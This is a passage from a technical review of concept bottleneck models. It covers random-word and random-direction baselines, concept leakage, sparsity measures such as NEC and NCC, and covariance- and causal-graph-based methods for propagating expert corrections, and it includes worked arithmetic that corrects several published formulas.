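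The second premise holds only for some tasks and some numbers of concepts. It is nearly true for everyday objects with dozens or hundreds of concepts, but Wang and Paschke's bird models were clearly more accurate with real concepts. That advantage shows only that the chosen directions are useful for telling species apart, because shuffling the names of the 400 concepts while keeping the vectors would not change the accuracy.

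Learned concepts can still be meaningful. In the Elements experiment, the model trained on the task's own images and the one trained on abstract patterns were both 100% accurate. When the correct rule replaced the final layer, the first still classified every image correctly, while the second's accuracy fell to 21%. With enough random directions, accuracy on this dataset also approaches that of the original network. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish the first model, which detects its concepts perfectly, from the second model or from random directions. That requires checking the scores against true concept labels or replacing the final layer with a known rule.

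Sparse autoencoders need a different random baseline because they may use only a few of their directions for each input. Suppose a network has 4,000 activations and an autoencoder has 100,000 random directions, of which it may use the 32 that match best. Those 32 would reconstruct only about a tenth of the squared length of a typical activation vector (own arithmetic). A trained autoencoder can easily do better, but good reconstruction is not evidence that its directions are named correctly. A person or a language model usually names each direction by looking at its highest-scoring inputs, and random directions have such inputs too. It is therefore more useful to name random directions by the same procedure and test how well each name predicts the scores on new inputs. One can also train a second autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts. If the second autoencoder's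 directions receive equally convincing names, the names are not evidence that the trained network has learned those concepts.

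## Random words and irrelevant vocabularies: does the concept's name matter?

A random direction is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A random word is a different control because a model still has to turn it into a score. In a label-free bottleneck, an image-text model such as CLIP does this. In other designs, an object detector or a multimodal language model marks the word as present or absent in each photograph. Even when the word is irrelevant to the task, the model's output can depend on what is in the picture, because the model has learned from millions of captioned pictures. For example, a detector given the phrase "bird pizza" may respond to plump birds, or to any bird.

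This control keeps the scoring system and changes only the words. If accuracy falls, the choice of words mattered, but possibly not because of their meaning.

### Findings from 2023

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions that name the possible classes. Researchers had been adding descriptions written by language models to these captions, such as "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud" and "strong winds" for a tornado. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random ones and found that CLIP classified about as well. Adding a broad concept for the whole dataset improved the results further. The captions still contained the class name, so CLIP could match a photograph to the word "tornado" regardless of the description.

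Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, left out the class names, which makes their test closer to a concept bottleneck. They had GPT-3 list visual attributes, scored every photograph against every attribute with CLIP, and trained one linear layer on the scores. For comparison, they replaced the attributes with random phrases of one to five English words. On the CUB bird photographs, 512 random phrases did as well as 512 GPT-3 attributes, and 256 were nearly as good. With 64 random phrases, accuracy dropped sharply.

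They also tried relevant but repetitive phrases, made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random phrases when the list was long and better when it was short. A long list needs variety, because a few hundred phrases about wing colour cannot tell 200 species apart. In a short list, each phrase has to be useful by itself.

Yan and colleagues suspect that random phrases work because their CLIP embeddings are nearly orthogonal, so 512 of them preserve all 512 numbers in CLIP's embedding of an image. Linear independence would be enough to preserve those numbers.

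To find a short list of good attributes, they trained a few free vectors to classify the photographs, kept them close to the region where CLIP places text, and then took the GPT-3 attribute nearest to each vector. Each name was therefore chosen only after training had found a useful direction. With 32 attributes found this way, the model identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 40.6% for 32 attributes drawn evenly from the pool and 64.1% for 400 selected ones. When they replaced the bird attributes with a pool written for the classes of ImageNet, 32 attributes gave 60.4%. This suggests that the search matters more than the starting vocabulary, although the ImageNet pool was not irrelevant, since ImageNet includes dozens of bird species.

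Yan and colleagues also compared human labels with CLIP's scores. A classifier trained on human yes-or-no labels for CUB's 312 attributes was right 47.4% of the time, and one trained on CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes was right 52.6% of the time. They attribute the difference to noise in the human labels. Part of the gain may also come from information leaking through the decimals of CLIP's scores.

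### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues used vocabularies that are less likely to describe photographs. One consisted of nouns, adjectives and verbs from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio", "emperors" and "bureaucratization". Another contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan". They compared these with concepts that GPT-3 had written for the classes. Some words in the Roman law list, such as "military" and "handle", could still describe something in an everyday photograph.

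They trained a concept encoder on the activations of a frozen ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, to predict the scores that an image-text model called SAIL gave to each word. A linear final layer then predicted the class from the encoder's output. With a linear encoder, the model was more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with either the Roman law terms or the random strings. A linear classifier applied directly to the activations reached 91.3%.

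They then put a ReLU between two layers of the encoder. This model was about 85% accurate on ImageNet100 with GPT-3's concepts, but with random strings its accuracy fell by roughly 25 points and varied more across ten training runs. Random strings also did much worse than real concepts on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to go through the concepts.

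#### Does the ReLU explain the fall?

The fall is real, but the explanation is doubtful. Write e for SAIL's embedding of an image and T for a matrix with the embedding of one word in each row. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the scores that the encoder has to predict are

c = T e

The encoder sees only the ResNet activations, a. Since training minimises the squared error, its best possible output is the average of c over all images with those activations:

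best scores = T × (average of e, given a)

The average on the right does not depend on the vocabulary. Roman law, random strings and GPT-3's concepts have different matrices T, so they give different linear mixtures of the same information. If a vocabulary is varied enough to span SAIL's embedding space, the final layer can undo the mixing. This holds whether or not the encoder contains a ReLU, so all such vocabularies would be equally accurate with a perfectly trained non-linear encoder (own derivation).

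The 25 points must therefore come from imperfect training, from the penalty on large class weights, or from a vocabulary that does not span the space. Imperfect training seems the most likely cause. A badly trained linear encoder still outputs linear functions of the activations, and 2,500 of those are usually enough to rebuild a linear classifier. But a non-linear encoder can make different non-linear errors for each concept, which a linear final layer cannot correct. The large variation between runs is also consistent with imperfect training.

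On this reading, the test measures how easily the encoder learns to reproduce a vocabulary's scores. Scores for relevant words may well be easier to learn, which is some evidence in favour of those words. But a score can be easy to predict without measuring the concept it is named after, as with a "boat" score that is high for every lake.

Even with the ReLU, the random strings gave about 60% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes (own arithmetic). If predictions depended on the meaning of the concepts, a string like "yeoxs" should not help to recognise anything. The vocabularies also differed in size, with 4,751 GPT-3 concepts and 2,500 random strings.

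#### Distillation and the leakage check

The non-linear model had a second training signal, distillation, in which its final layer learned to imitate the linear classifier that works directly on the activations. Distillation raised the model's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, where the classifier it imitated reached 47.3%.

Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled models still need checking for leakage, even though their most active concepts look relevant. In their set-up, distillation acts on the final layer and leaves the concept scores unchanged, so it can't add extra information to the scores. But it encourages the final layer to use any extra information already there, because that layer is trained to imitate a classifier that was not required to use concepts.

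The check is hard to carry out because these datasets mostly lack true concept labels, a problem that *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes for image-text scores in general. Even when the measures can be computed, a good score needs interpreting. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' two measures to four designs, with one training run each. Leakage about the class was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck. It was 0.002 for an energy-based model, which predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so there is little reason for those concepts to leak class information.

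### Measuring a vocabulary before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject a bad vocabulary without training a model on it. They standardise the image-text model's scores, take the 100 highest for an image, and convert them into shares pₖ that add up to 1, with higher scores getting exponentially larger shares. The entropy of those shares is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

H reaches its maximum of ln 100, or about 4.61, when all 100 concepts score the same, and it is lower when a few stand out. A relevant vocabulary should have a few words that fit each picture especially well, while words from Roman law should all fit a picture of a goldfish about equally well. A second version averages the scores over each class before computing H.

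With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, equivalent to an even spread over about 39, 90 and 96 concepts. Differences in list length don't explain the gap, because pure noise would give an entropy of about 4.52 with 4,751 scores and about 4.51 with 2,500 (own arithmetic).

The measure works much less well with other image-text models. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on ImageNet100 of a concept model that uses each of them with relevant concepts and the same ResNet:

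| Image-text model | GPT-3 concepts | Roman law | Random strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 | 85.6% |
| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 | 89.2% |
| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.522 | 90.1% |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 | 87.0% |

With CLIP, a Roman law vocabulary looks as suitable for these photographs as concepts written for them. On CUB, it has a lower, and therefore better, entropy than the annotated bird attributes (4.422 against 4.456). Across three datasets and four image-text models, the relevant vocabulary has the lowest entropy in eight of twelve cases, and Roman law in the other four. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant vocabularies as clear and consistent, but add that users must judge a vocabulary separately for each image-text model.

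SAIL separates the vocabularies best but gives the least accurate concept model, both here and with the three other image networks tested. The ReLU experiment also used SAIL's scores. Since CLIP's scores hardly distinguish Roman law from relevant concepts, the 25-point fall might be much smaller with CLIP.

Another experiment used the entropy to clean up a vocabulary that was three-quarters bird attributes and one-quarter random words. Repeatedly removing the concept that raised the entropy most picked a random word 17.9% of the time, compared with 13.7% for removing concepts at random. Random removal should pick one about 25% of the time, so the 13.7% is puzzling, and the entropy-guided figure is also below 25%.

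### Limiting how many concepts a decision may use

Random words do best when there are many of them, so an obvious remedy is to let each decision use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose. It is the average number of non-zero class weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero class weights) / (number of classes)

They train the final layer with sparsity penalties of different strengths and compare models at the same NEC. At an NEC of 5, each bird species may use about five concepts from the whole list.

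A limit of this kind removes most of what random directions can do. In a space of 512 activations, five random directions cover about 1% of the squared length of a given class's ideal weights. If the best five of 512 random directions are chosen for the final layer, they cover about 8% (own arithmetic). A named concept that suits the class doesn't depend on chance overlap, so real concepts should do better than random directions when the limit is tight.

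In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) object that a low NEC also shrinks the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves at most 15 concepts for the whole model. A class may need more than five, since a pineapple, for example, can appear peeled or growing in a field. They instead count the concepts that contribute to each decision. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach a set share of the total, averaged over images and classes. They set the share at 95%.

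In one of their examples, a model recognises a great grey shrike. The contributions are 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for "gray body with white underparts", 1.6 for "white wingbars on gray wings", 0.3 and 0.23 for two more concepts, and zero for the rest. They total 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The top three concepts contribute 7.99 and the top four contribute 8.29, so this decision counts as using four concepts (own arithmetic).

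Their own model had non-zero weights on 271 of its bird concepts at an NCC of 5 and on 253 at an NEC of 5. NCC and NEC are the same when the share is 100%.

### Bird pizza

De Santis and colleagues used the random-word test to check whether such limits are enough. They took random dictionary words of three to eight letters and put "bird" in front of each, giving phrases like "bird pizza". The prefix made the annotating system more likely to find the phrase in at least some photographs. They kept the number of concepts the same and replaced every name before annotation.

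They applied this to VLG-CBM, in which a language model writes concepts for each class and Grounding DINO looks for them. With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the underlying network's accuracy of 76.7% at an NCC of about 1.5, meaning that one or two phrases were enough for a decision. The real concepts did no better than the random phrases.

The cause is the way VLG-CBM annotates its training images. It assigns each concept to particular classes and searches for it only in photographs of those classes. Suppose it assigns "bird pizza" to the herring gull. Grounding DINO detects a bird in many of the gull photographs and marks the phrase as present. VLG-CBM labels the phrase absent from photographs of every other species without searching them. The "bird pizza" labels are then almost the same as the "herring gull" labels, and a detector trained on them learns to recognise herring gulls.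 The final layer needs only one non-zero weight per species to identify it.

Limiting the number of concepts does not prevent this problem, because the limit restricts how many scores a class may use, not how much each score can contain. It may even make the problem look like a success, since an explanation with one concept is as short as possible.

When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every phrase on every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts now gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones at tight limits.

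They ran the same test on their own method, M-CBM, which extracts directions from the image network with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, names each direction from its highest-scoring images, then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. M-CBM with real names was more accurate than both versions with random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5. From an NCC of about 10 upwards, random phrases were about as accurate as real names.

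The following table gives the accuracies they report with real concepts. "Average" is the mean over NCC limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30:

| Method | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | ImageNet, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP | 38.2% | 49.0% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
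| VLG-CBM, every image annotated | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Underlying network, no concepts | 76.7% | – | 79.4% | 76.2% |

DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder, but on CLIP, and names each direction after the closest word. The ImageNet cell for VLG-CBM is empty because annotating every image would have taken about 300 days on one GPU. The last row doesn't apply to DN-CBM, which runs on CLIP's own networks.

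The averages for birds are closer together than the results at an NCC of 5, except for DN-CBM's. This would be expected if looser limits let most methods recover the network's accuracy whatever their concepts mean.

#### Accurate models with poor concepts

Two other results from the same work suggest that bird accuracy depends only weakly on the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues tested VLG-CBM's concept scores against its own kind of annotation on new photographs, the average AUC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.46 for the worst tenth of concepts. The model still identified 69% of the birds using about five concepts per decision. Its top reasons for the shrike included the absence of red shoulders and the absence of a "large black spider".

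They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a weaker open model, InternVL3.5. On birds, M-CBM's concept AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.74, but its accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, the AUC fell by a similar amount, from 0.89 to 0.71, but accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% to 56.8%. They suggest that telling the birds apart takes less information, which makes leakage easier. The bird network had also been trained on these 200 species, so almost any score computed from its activations will contain some information about the species.

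Some published vocabularies are close to random words. DN-CBM classified a photograph of a melanoma correctly, but the only concepts that contributed noticeably were "magnesium" and "ted". Its confidence was 17%, barely above the 14% of an even guess among seven diagnoses, so the constants in the final layer probably contributed more to the prediction than the concepts did.

De Santis and colleagues concede that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, because models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

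### Random nouns in language models

A vocabulary control has to work differently for language models because there is no image to score. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) study concepts with many members (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years). For each member, they collected sentences that end with it, such as one about the Great Pyramid of Giza that ends with "Egypt", and recorded the model's activations just before the last word. They then tried ten methods for finding the region of the activations that represents the concept, which might be a single direction, a subspace or a curve.

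To test a region, the researchers drew random points from it and mixed them into the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. Another language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, remained fluent and still followed the instruction. The researchers also measured how many different members came up in the answers. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

The control is a seventh list of everyday nouns with no common category, including "rain", "door", "chair" and "bread", with sentences built in the same way. If a method found a region for these nouns that worked as well as its region for animals, it would evidently find one for any list of words.

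Such a comparison is fair only if the model knows the words on both lists equally well. Appapogu and colleagues measured how often the right word was among the model's five likeliest continuations:

| Language model | Animals | Countries | Random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 71% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 91% | 94% | 96% |

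The nouns were easier than the animals for all four models, so unfamiliar words could not explain a worse result for the nouns. The noun list is not perfectly neutral, because "bus" and "train" are also on the vehicle list and "bird" is a category of animal.

A real category also has members that nobody put on the list, whereas a list of nouns such as "rain", "door" and "chair" has no further members for a method to discover. On Gemma-3-1B, the region found by factor analysis, a classical statistical method, produced 72 mentions of animals that had not been in its data, while ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction, produced 6.

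The benchmark also includes a random-direction baseline, which keeps the centre of a concept's activations and draws points evenly in all directions around it. On Gemma-3-1B it scored 1.39, compared with 1.59 for the best method and 0.99 for sparse autoencoder features. On the other three models it did substantially worse than the subspace methods. The baseline is only partly random, because its centre comes from real examples of the concept. Random directions around the origin would have done much worse.

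### What a fair baseline must hold equal

Whether random phrases do as well as real concepts depends heavily on the experimental setup. Yan and colleagues found no difference on birds with 512 phrases, but real concepts beat random phrases by 13 points in Wang and Paschke's flat model with 400. Both teams used CLIP's scores. The number of phrases is unlikely to fully explain the different results, because Wang and Paschke's real concepts came from a method that selects a useful subset, and the two teams may also have trained and penalised the final layer differently.

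Vocabularies must be the same size after filtering, because many methods drop or merge concepts. M-CBM, for example, ended up with 195 bird concepts when used with InternVL3.5 and 278 with GPT-4.1. It is also best to compare at several sizes and to select the random words in the same way as the real concepts.

Equal sparsity means the same NEC or NCC, not the same penalty, because random concepts tend to need larger weights to unmix them and so are penalized more heavily. For the same reason, an experimenter should tune the training separately for each vocabulary, especially with a non-linear encoder. They should also draw several random vocabularies to see how much the result varies. The image network and the image-text model must be the same in both arms. Even then, a result obtained with SAIL may not hold for CLIP, and one obtained with a network trained on bird species may not hold for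 a general network.

Accidental differences are easiest to introduce during annotation, so both vocabularies need the same annotator, images and rule about which classes to search. De Santis and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's assignment of concepts to classes when they swapped the names, which is how they found that the results came from the assignment rather than the names. In their test of M-CBM, however, the two conditions differed slightly. GPT-4.1 saw 25 example pictures with each real name but none with the random phrases, because pictures could have given away the original concept. On CUB's own attributes, such pictures raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the human labels from 65.9% to 69.5%, so some of the advantage of M-CBM's real names may come from the pictures.

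One could separate the effect of the name from that of the pictures by changing only the name, so that GPT-4.1 sees the same 25 long-tailed birds under the heading "bird pizza". If accuracy stayed as high as with "long tail", the pictures alone would be defining the concept.

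## Models built to represent relations between concepts

Most of the models discussed so far score each concept separately, so any relation between "grey wing" and "grey tail" is a by-product of training. Other models represent such relations explicitly, mainly to make interventions more efficient. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting "grey wing" changes only that score, so the expert has to correct "grey tail" separately. With an explicit relation, one correction can update both. This might also avoid the contradictory combinations that Verghese and colleagues suspected were making partial corrections harmful.

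### Filling in concepts from their neighbours

The simplest method, from Raman and colleagues' 2024 paper, works with an existing model. An expert supplies the true values of some concepts. For each remaining concept, the algorithm finds the q known concepts whose vectors are nearest to its own and fills in the average of their values. The final layer predicts the class from the supplied and filled-in values.

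In run 1 of the invented five-concept model from the stability tests, the vectors were 0 for "grey wing", 3 for "hooked beak", 7 for "red head" and 8 for "red throat". An expert confirms that a bird has grey wings but no hooked beak and no red head. With q = 2, the known concepts nearest to "red throat" are "red head" and "hooked beak", both absent, so the algorithm fills in their average, 0. In run 2, the vectors were 5, 6, 0 and 2, in the same order, and the nearest known concepts are "red head" and "grey wing". The algorithm now fills in 0.5, although the bird and the expert's answers are the same (own arithmetic).

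This simple version ignores the detector's score, even when the throat is in full view. In their experiments, Raman and colleagues therefore mixed the filled-in value ĉ with the detector's score g, intending to rely more on ĉ when the neighbours are similar. Their printed formula, (1 − w)ĉ + g, where w is the average similarity, instead gives ĉ less weight as similarity rises. With w = 0.9, ĉ = 1 and g = 0.2, it gives 0.3, while the weighted average they describe, wĉ + (1 − w)g, gives 0.92 (own arithmetic).

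Averaging also can't represent mutual exclusion. The paper opens with an example of inferring "black body" from "white body", but confirming a white body can only raise the average for a black one. This matters less in the experiments on CUB, because the researchers divided the 112 concepts into 28 groups of mutually exclusive alternatives and corrected a whole group at a time.

They tested the method on concept embedding models. The label basis records how often concepts occur together in the training labels. On CUB, neighbours from this basis raised accuracy when the expert had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups. Outside that range, there were either few corrections to copy from or few groups left to fill in. Neighbours from concept activation vectors and concept embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10%. A model trained for 50 epochs did better with the label basis than one trained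 for 100 epochs without it.

The label basis also generally helped on the coloured digits and dSprites, but only after the researchers deliberately undertrained the models, which otherwise reached perfect accuracy. On the chest X-rays, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy with or without the method.

On CUB, retraining changed the neighbours of the two harmful kinds of vector almost completely, so copying from those neighbours is close to copying from concepts picked at random. The real relations did clearly better than this near-random baseline, but they come from a table of labels, not from the network. The test birds also belonged to the same 200 species as the training birds, so the same concepts occurred together in both sets.

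#### The two theorems

Raman and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first claims that label vectors from enough images give accurate co-occurrence rates, meaning the probability that concept j is present given that concept i is. With k concepts, it says that the largest error among all pairs reaches ε with a probability of at most δ whenever the number of images, n, satisfies

n > (3 / ε²θ) ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k²))

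where θ is the smallest co-occurrence rate. The number inside the logarithm lies between 0 and 1, so the logarithm is negative and the condition holds for every n, even a single image. A minus sign is missing. The proof requires

1 − (1 − exp(−nθε²/3))^(k²) < δ

and solving this for n gives

n > −(3 / ε²θ) ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k²))

For 112 concepts, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and a smallest rate θ of 0.1, the corrected bound requires about 37,000 images, but the researchers trained on 4,796 bird images. If any two concepts exclude each other, θ is 0 and no number of images is enough (own arithmetic). The proof also bounds only overestimates and treats the pairs as independent. The basic idea still holds, because observed frequencies approach the true ones as data accumulate.

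The second theorem bounds the loss when noise of size ε in those rates makes the algorithm choose the wrong partner for a concept. The bound adds up, over the known concepts, each possible loss times the probability of the mistake. As printed, it subtracts the best partner's rate from the others', so it is never positive, while the loss is never negative. The proof subtracts in the correct order. If the best partner has a rate of 0.9, the only alternative has a rate of 0.7 and the noise is 0.1, the corrected bound is about 0.005. If both rates are noisy, which the proof does not cover, the bound should be about 0.016 (own arithmetic).

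The theorem also uses the rates in the wrong direction. Filling in "black" from "dark" requires the share of dark birds that are black, but the printed definition uses the share of black birds that are dark, which is all of them. Even with these corrections, the theorem is about choosing a partner for a concept and does not directly address class accuracy.

### A learned covariance

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the relations into the concept layer. Their network predicts a logit for each concept, a number that a fixed function converts into a probability, with 0 corresponding to 50%. It treats the logits as uncertain and jointly normally distributed, with a mean μᵢ for each concept and a covariance Σᵢⱼ for each pair. When an expert corrects concept i, its logit moves to a new value, η′ᵢ, and the mean of every other concept j becomes

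μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(η′ᵢ − μᵢ)

To choose η′ᵢ, they move the logit toward the expert's answer as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations for one concept. Koh and colleagues used fixed percentiles of the training scores, but if a confident prediction already lies beyond the percentile, the other concepts would move the wrong way.

Suppose "grey wing" has a mean logit of −1 and "grey tail" a mean logit of −0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 38%. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. When the expert confirms the grey wing, the wing's logit rises by 2.58 and the tail's by 0.8 × 2.58, or about 2.06. The tail's new logit is 1.56, a probability of 83%. If the photograph had clearly shown a brown tail and the detector had given "grey tail" a logit of −6, the same correction would raise it only to −3.94, a probability of 2% (own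 arithmetic, using the probability at the mean). Clear evidence about the tail therefore outweighs the correlation, provided the detector bases its tail logit on the tail itself.

The final layer receives only yes-or-no concept values, which is meant to limit leakage. The covariance matrix can be the same for all images (the global version) or predicted separately for each one (the amortised version). The amortised version has a penalty that discourages unnecessary dependencies.

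They tested the amortised and global versions on artificial data, on CUB, and on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts written by GPT-3 and labelled by CLIP. Before any corrections, both were about as accurate as the alternatives. On CUB, the amortised version identified 69.9% of the birds and the global version 68.2%, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no values and 69.6% for a concept embedding model.

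The benefit appears once an expert starts correcting concepts, beginning with those whose probability is closest to 50%. In the curves Vandenhirtz and colleagues present, both concept and class accuracy rise more steeply per correction than in the other models, including over the first few corrections. An older model that predicts each concept from the ones predicted before it caught up only when the expert had corrected nearly all of them, and it took 15 times as long to run. None of these tests changed which concepts occur together.

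*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix to a bottleneck that is already trained.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* found that this made corrections more effective than in the original bottleneck. When training included simulated corrections, the model's class accuracy rose above that of the fully trained stochastic model after about 20 corrections, but its concept accuracy did not.

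Two other designs use corrections to some concepts to update the rest, without a covariance matrix. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* trains a network to score how well an image, a list of concepts and a class fit together. After a correction, the model searches for the best-fitting values of the other concepts. The same scores yield conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a gull with grey wings has a grey tail. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* trains a separate module to revise the uncorrected concepts after each correction.

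### Models with a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, so it can show that smoking causes bronchitis and not the reverse. A covariance is symmetric and can't show this direction. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a family of concept graph models in which some concepts feed into other concepts instead of directly into the output.

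De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a model in three steps:

1. A search algorithm finds a graph that fits the concept labels. Where the data can't settle the direction of an arrow, it leaves a plain line.
2. A language model, supplied with relevant documents, turns each line into an arrow or deletes it as a spurious correlation. It answers each question ten times, and the most frequent answer counts.
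3. A neural network computes an embedding for each concept from the input. Concepts without causes in the graph come straight from their embeddings. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, and its embedding determines the weights.

They checked the first two steps on five published networks whose true arrows are known:

| Network | True arrows | Errors, data alone | Errors after the language model |
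|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The Sachs result shows the limits of co-occurrence data. The 17 errors gave a distance score of 3.4, exactly 17 times the penalty for a connection without a direction, so the search had evidently found every connection but no directions. The language model then gave ten connections the right direction. The new score of 1.83 implies that it also deleted six real connections and gave one the wrong direction (own calculation). These networks are well known, so the language model may have seen them in training and could help less on a new problem.

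Without corrections, the model was about as accurate as other concept models. When concepts were corrected in order from causes to effects, accuracy on the downstream concepts and the class improved faster than in the other models. Part of this advantage comes from the order of the corrections. In this design, setting a concept changes only its effects, so correcting "bronchitis" wouldn't make "smoker" more likely, though a doctor would draw that inference.

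#### A successor with a given graph

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, assume that the arrows are already known and learn only the probabilities attached to them. After a correction, they combine two predictions for the remaining concepts. One comes from the image and ignores the correction's effects. The other comes from the graph and includes those effects but ignores the image. The combined probability is proportional to

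(image prediction)^(1−α) × (graph prediction)^α

where α sets how much the graph counts.

On ordinary test data, their model was slightly better than the alternatives or about equal to them. It had a much larger lead when they made the images hard to read. With pairs of handwritten digits turned upside down, the network recognised fewer than 20% of the digits, and correcting one digit put the model 23% ahead of the next best. On upside-down photographs of faces with five labelled attributes, correcting two attributes put it 24% ahead. It also performed best after corrections when the digits' colours were reversed from those in training.

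In all these tests, α was 0.9, so the image had little influence. Suppose the graph has an arrow from wing colour to tail colour, and grey wings give a 90% chance of a grey tail. An expert confirms that the wings are grey, but the tail in the image is clearly brown, and the image network gives only a 1% chance that it is grey. The combined probability of a grey tail is still 82%. With α at 0.3, the best value on ordinary images, it is 7% (own arithmetic). The model with α at 0.9 takes a shortcut, by the criterion that clear evidence should override a correlation. Relying on the graph is reasonable for an upside-down digit that the network can't recognise, but it would be a mistake for a tail in full view.

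The model also requires that the class causes none of the concepts and that no unlisted factor causes several of them. These conditions hold for the version of Asia that De Felice and colleagues use, where the class is shortness of breath, a symptom. They fail when the class is a bird's species, which determines its plumage, and for many diagnoses, where the disease causes the findings on the X-ray. Their bird dataset avoids the problem by replacing the species with an invented class, "survival", which the researchers' own rules determine from camouflage, hunting ability and flight adaptation.

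### The objection that a covariance is still a correlation

De Felice and colleagues object that stochastic bottlenecks and earlier concept graph models capture only associations, which makes them vulnerable to spurious correlations in the data. For example, if a doctor at a screening clinic confirms a lung lesion, a covariance learned from hospital X-rays would raise the predicted probability of a support device, though few of the clinic's patients have one. An ordinary bottleneck would not change the device score, so here the explicit relation makes the device prediction worse.

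The objection is weaker for corrections made in the setting where the model was trained. The doctor making the correction is reporting a lesion, not causing one. Whatever the cause of a correlation, it is the right basis for inferring what else is likely given her report, as long as it also holds for the new patients.

The best test of the objection would therefore change how often concepts occur together. De Felice and colleagues ran such a test with coloured digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd, and the concepts included the digit and its colour. All odd digits were green in training, while all even digits were green at test time. The search algorithm connected colour with oddness, and the language model deleted the connection.

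Before any corrections, every model failed, including the causal one, because the networks that read the images had learned the colour shortcut. Once an expert supplied the digit, the causal model was right about 90% of the time, a much larger improvement than in any other model. However, the test can't show that the covariance caused the stochastic model's poor performance, because ordinary bottlenecks, which don't pass corrections on to other concepts, also did worse than the causal model. The researchers attribute this to the direct connection from colour to the answer, which all the alternatives kept.

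Chen and Zhao's tests include a stochastic bottleneck, but they don't settle the matter either. Rotating the images or reversing the colours changes how the digits look, but not which digits occur together. The probabilities their model learned for those combinations in training therefore still held in the test.

### Inspecting and correcting a relation

Defenders of explicit relations can reply that users can at least see them and remove the wrong ones. In an ordinary bottleneck, a coincidence in the training data may influence thousands of weights without appearing anywhere as a relation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues show the global covariance for CUB as a table of correlations between the 112 concepts. They mention that a user could edit the matrix, but leave this for future work.

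Checking and correcting the table is difficult. It has 6,216 different pairs (own arithmetic), and it describes how concepts vary together once the network has seen the image, which isn't the same as how often they occur together in the dataset. The more accurate version computes a new matrix for every image, so it has no single table to correct.

Editing one entry can also make the whole matrix invalid. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between wing and back colour and 0.9 between back and tail colour. The correlation between wing and tail colour then can't be 0, because the matrix would have a determinant of −0.62 (own arithmetic), and a covariance matrix can't have a negative determinant. A user who considers the link between wing and tail spurious would have to change other entries too.

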